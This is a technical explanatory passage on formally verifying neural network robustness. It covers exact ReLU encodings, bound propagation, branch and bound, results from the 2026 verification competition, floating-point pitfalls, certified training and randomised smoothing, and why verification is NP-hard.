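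In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that a model produces an undesirable response to each test prompt. They then extrapolated how the highest probabilities grew with the number of prompts to forecast the risk for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts. The forecasts assume that later prompts resemble those in the test, so they don't cover an attacker who searches for the worst prompt.

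## What can exhaustive verification settle, and why is the general problem hard?

Searches and estimates can suggest that a failure near a training example is unlikely, but only a proof can rule it out. A complete verifier treats the network as a set of equations and determines whether any input in the region around that example gives the wrong class the highest score.

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, whose margin for the bad class is

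$$m(x)=-1+15\max(x-0.9,\,0).$$

The network outputs the bad class wherever m is positive. At x = 0 the ReLU is off and the gradient is zero, so a local search that starts there never moves. One random start in twenty would land above 0.9, where the gradient is useful. But that chance shrinks quickly if several inputs have to be in the right range at once, as in the earlier four-pixel example.

### Encoding a ReLU exactly

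Let z be the input to a ReLU and y its output, and suppose we know that z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Tjeng and colleagues add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and replace y = max(z, 0) with four inequalities:

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le z-l(1-a).$$

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. So the inequalities hold exactly when y = max(z, 0). The other layers of a ReLU network are already linear, so the whole check becomes a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers.

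In the example, z = x − 0.9, l = −1.9 and u = 0.1. The solver has two cases to try:

- With a = 0, the unit is off and m = −1, so there are no failures.
- With a = 1, x is between 0.9 and 1 and m = −1 + 15(x − 0.9), which is positive when x is above about 0.967.

The solver can return x = 1, where m = 0.5. If the weight were 9 instead of 15, m would be at most −0.1 in the second case, and the two cases together would prove that the network never outputs the bad class.

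A network with k ReLUs has up to 2ᵏ combinations of cases. As *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains, a solver that splits every ReLU may need exponentially many calls to a linear solver. The *Reluplex* algorithm delays splitting by temporarily allowing a unit's input and output to violate the ReLU function. It then tries to repair them, and splits the unit into two cases only if the repairs keep failing. On the 300-unit collision-avoidance networks, the number of nested splits always stayed well below 300.

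### Bounds, and why loose ones are safe

Verifiers avoid most splits by computing limits on what the network can output. Consider another one-input network, again with x between −1 and 1:

$$m(x)=-0.5+\max(x,0)-\max(x-0.2,\,0).$$

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries lower and upper bounds through each layer. If the inputs to a linear layer Wx + b have midpoints c and half-widths r, the outputs have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU replaces any negative bound with zero. Here the first ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1 and the second's between 0 and 0.8, so m is at most −0.5 + 1 − 0 = 0.5. This bound is loose because no single x gives 1 for the first ReLU and 0 for the second.

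Linear bounds keep track of x. Over this range, max(x, 0) is at most (x + 1)/2, and max(x − 0.2, 0) is at least (x − 0.2)/2, so

$$m(x)\le-0.5+\frac{x+1}{2}-\frac{x-0.2}{2}=0.1.$$

The bound is tighter but still positive, so the verifier splits the range at zero. For x ≤ 0, both ReLUs output 0 and m = −0.5. For x ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs x and the second outputs at least x − 0.2, so m is at most −0.5 + x − (x − 0.2) = −0.3. m is negative in both cases, which proves that no failure exists.

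Each of these upper bounds is at or above the true maximum of m. A negative bound therefore proves that no failure exists, while a positive one could mean that a failure exists or that the bound is loose. When the bound is positive, an incomplete verifier returns "unknown", so loose bounds can prevent a proof but never lead to a false one. A complete verifier keeps splitting the problem and bounding the pieces, as branch-and-bound attacks do, until it has ruled out failures in every piece, found a failure or run out of time.

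*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) applies branch and bound to attackers who may change a few pixels by any amount. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. With a linear bound, the worst set consists of the five pixels that can move the bound most, so the program can bound all the sets without listing them. If this bound doesn't give a proof, the program splits the sets into groups and bounds each group. If a group is still unresolved and the program can't split it, it passes the group to a mixed-integer solver.

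At a limit of five pixels, FocusBranch verified 87.2% of the candidate images on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the strongest earlier verifier. Deng and colleagues prove that their program's positive answers are correct if the mixed-integer solver is correct.

### The first exact result, and what makes a network slow to verify

Tjeng and colleagues were the first to determine the exact error rate of an MNIST classifier under perturbations with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, which was 4.38%. The best incomplete verifier had previously shown only that the rate was at most 5.82%.

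The classifier has 4,804 ReLUs, far too many to split one by one. But in the small region around a typical digit, bounds show that all but about 121 are always on or always off. The solver only has to consider splitting the remaining ones, which Tjeng and colleagues call unstable. The table compares five networks. "Certified" training, explained below, optimises a provable bound.

| MNIST network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs, average | Classes ruled out by bounds, average | Time per digit |
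|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Certified | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Convolutional, larger | Certified | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| Convolutional | Adversarial, with PGD | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| Fully connected | Adversarial, with PGD | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
| Fully connected | Certified, another method | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |

The 500-unit network took longer to verify than the one with 48,064 units because a far larger share of its ReLUs were unstable and the bounds ruled out none of the classes. Checking for one bad class can be quicker than checking for every wrong class, since the check can end as soon as the bounds rule out that class.

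Verification time also depends heavily on the bounds l and u on each unit. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced them with a single symmetric limit, the average time per digit for the first network rose from 3.5 seconds to over an hour, mostly because computing the bounds took much longer.

### What current verifiers can solve

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 programs did on a common set of problems. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 instances. Each instance consisted of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit, usually a few minutes or less.

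The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 instances, or 93.8%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the instances came from one benchmark of tiny sentence classifiers. Without that benchmark, the share solved falls to 90.9%. The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on nine of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved |
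|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Logic puzzles encoded as networks | up to 35,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80.0% |
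| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80.0% |
| Certified networks, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet | – | 60 | 27 | 11 | 63.3% |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |

These percentages do not estimate how often verification works on a typical image. The ResNet and transformer benchmarks exclude images that a basic bound could settle, and the certified-network benchmark includes by design cases that α,β-CROWN failed to solve in 1,000 seconds.

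A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, though some of those properties allowed only a few pixels to change. It left more than a third of the transformer instances unsolved, even though those networks have fewer than 80,000 parameters and each pixel could change by at most 1/255.

Verification has become much faster on older problems. The original runs on the ACAS Xu properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three programs have now solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

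The traffic-sign networks, whose weights and activations are mostly restricted to −1 and 1, are the closest to the traffic-light example. The 45 properties allowed perturbations of 1 to 15 pixel steps. No program proved any of them, and the winner found failures for 36.

### Can we trust the answers?

A counterexample is easy to check in principle, but rounding makes borderline cases hard to judge. In earlier competitions, organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a small tolerance. One program could then prove a property while another reported a counterexample slightly outside the permitted region, and both could count as correct.

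In 2026, every counterexample's input had to lie exactly within the permitted region. The organisers ran the network on that input with a fixed version of standard software. A program got full points if the output violated the property, even if only within a tolerance of 0.0001. But the counterexample refuted other programs' claimed proofs only if the output violated the property without that tolerance.

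The proofs get no comparable check. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, but a false proof loses points only if another program finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a program called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 instances, compared with the winner's 123. The benchmark's proposers had removed nearly every instance with a known failure, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose faulty verifiers. We can't tell from the scores whether the extra 77 proofs are valid.

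Such doubts are reasonable because some programs made mistakes. The organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with one from the winner. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

Even a valid proof may not apply to the network as it runs. Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Suppose a network computes the bad class's margin as

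$$0.5-\big((s+1)-s\big),\qquad s=16{,}777{,}216.$$

The exact answer is −0.5, so a verifier could correctly prove that the bad class loses, but the running network computes +0.5 and outputs the bad class.

Ordinary networks rarely contain such large numbers, so their rounding errors are much smaller and matter mainly when the margin is close to zero. Someone who builds a network to deceive a verifier could make these errors matter more. The verifier's own calculations also involve rounding, which it can account for by rounding every bound in the safe direction. PyRAT, which came third, does account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. *Reluplex* suggests repeating the final steps in exact arithmetic.

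### Training networks that are easier to prove robust

Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst point PGD finds, while certified training lowers an upper bound on the true worst-case loss. With interval bounds, the program computes a score that the true class can't fall below and a score that each other class can't exceed, then applies cross-entropy to these scores. If the result is below log 2, the network provably gives the right label throughout the ball.

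Training on this bound alone makes a network cautious, because it has to keep its intervals narrow as well as classify correctly. The method called MTL-IBP therefore mixes the two losses:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{interval}}.$$

A larger α makes proofs easier but usually lowers ordinary accuracy.

Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the certified-network benchmark, trained six networks this way and describes them as state of the art. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified figure in the table and the last column, which counts every unresolved image as robust.

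| Images and ℓ∞ limit | Network | Unperturbed accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
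| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

Certified training has improved substantially since Tjeng and colleagues' tests, in which the best certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 were 49.8% at 2/255 and 22.4% at 8/255.

The best network on RobustBench keeps 75.28% accuracy under attack at 8/255, more than twice the best certified figure here. The two figures come from different networks, and the attack figure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Weak proofs still explain little of the low certified figure, because the standard network's true robust accuracy at 8/255 can't exceed 36.83%. It classifies only 57.19% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 93.6% for the RobustBench network. At this limit, making a network provable has greatly reduced its accuracy.

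At 2/255, slow verification is a bigger obstacle. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy but could be the more robust of the two, because the verifier left 14% of its images unresolved. Across all six networks, the unresolved images used about 35 days of computing time.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives certificates for networks too large for branch and bound, by changing the classifier. Given an image, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies, runs the original network on each, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the network gives the winning label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, then the smoothed classifier's label is the same everywhere within ℓ2 distance

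$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Ford and colleagues tested this same relation between noise errors and distance, where the error rate is 1 − p. For an ordinary classifier, the relation depends on the boundary being flat, but smoothing guarantees it because a flat boundary is then the worst case.

Nobody can try every noisy copy, so p has to be estimated from a sample. Suppose 10,000 copies at σ = 0.25 all get the label "cat". We can then be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.9993, which gives a certified radius of 0.80. If 100,000 copies all get that label, the radius rises only to 0.95. The certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and it applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

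The method suits ℓ2 limits much better than ℓ∞ limits. To cover the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image, the certified ℓ2 radius must be at least 1.74. At σ = 0.25, the classifier would have to give the same label to trillions of noisy copies of the image. More noise reduces the number needed, but it also makes the image harder to classify.

### Why the general problem is hard

*Reluplex* proves that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, using a problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", where each variable is true (1) or false (0). The task is to find values that satisfy every clause. No known algorithm solves all 3-SAT formulas in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

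A single ReLU can compute whether a clause holds. "Not x₃" is 1 − x₃, so for this clause the network computes

$$y=1-\max\big(0,\;1-x_1-x_2-(1-x_3)\big).$$

A unit can represent a three-variable clause by outputting y = 0 when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1, and y = 1 for every other combination of zeros and ones. If a network has one such unit for each of n clauses and adds up their outputs, the total is n exactly when the inputs satisfy the whole formula. A program that can tell whether any input produces n can therefore solve 3-SAT.

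The inputs must also be prevented from taking values such as 0.5. The extra unit that *Reluplex* prints for this purpose does allow 0.5, but this is easy to repair. The function t(x) = x − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. We can then write the question as a check for a bad class with margin

$$m(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}y_j-n+\tfrac12-3n\sum_i t(x_i).$$

If some assignment satisfies the formula, m is ½ there. If none does, m is at most −½ throughout the cube, because the last term outweighs any gain from fractional inputs. The cube is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around a uniformly mid-grey image. Deciding whether any image in this ball is classified as the bad class is therefore equivalent to deciding whether the formula has a solution.

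A single input is enough to demonstrate a failure, but complexity theorists generally expect that some robust networks have no polynomial-length proof of their robustness in any proof system.

Approximating the minimum adversarial distortion is also hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time program can certify a safe radius below the true minimum ℓ1 distortion and guarantee that it is within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of that minimum for every network with n neurons. Here o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2, but this figure is only an illustration because the theorem describes large n.

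Finding a robust classifier can also be hard, even when one exists. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) constructs a task with two classes that a simple linear classifier can learn to separate, though not robustly. A learner with unlimited computing time could find a robust classifier from a modest number of examples, but the paper proves that no efficient algorithm can do so if it sees the data only through approximate averages. Many standard learning methods work this way, since gradient descent uses average gradients. In outline, one coordinate encodes the label so weakly that an attacker can erase it, while the robust signal lies along a hidden direction that ordinary averages do not reveal.

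More generally, standard cryptographic assumptions imply that there are classifiers with misclassified neighbours that no efficient search can find.

### How hard are ordinary networks?

These theorems show that some networks defeat every efficient method, but not that training produces such networks. For Tjeng and colleagues' first MNIST network, 121 unstable ReLUs allow about 10³⁶ on/off combinations, but their solver explored on average fewer than two search-tree nodes per digit, and none for at least half the digits.

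We can't tell from a problem's worst-case form which instances are difficult in practice. Four programs in the 2026 competition solved all 100 of the networks that encode 3-SAT formulas, which had at most 100 variables. The best program solved only 63.3% of the certified-network instances, even though those networks weren't built to encode logic problems. Large networks with many unstable units can take too long to verify even when they don't resemble the worst case.

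The competition also included networks whose designers had hidden failures from PGD. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that searches only with PGD, found none of these failures, while the two best programs found 45 and 39. On the certified networks, SuperSimple found all 11 failures that any program found. That suggests hidden failures are less common in networks that nobody designed to contain them. However, the best program left 22 of the 60 instances on the certified networks unresolved, and some of these may contain failures that PGD missed.
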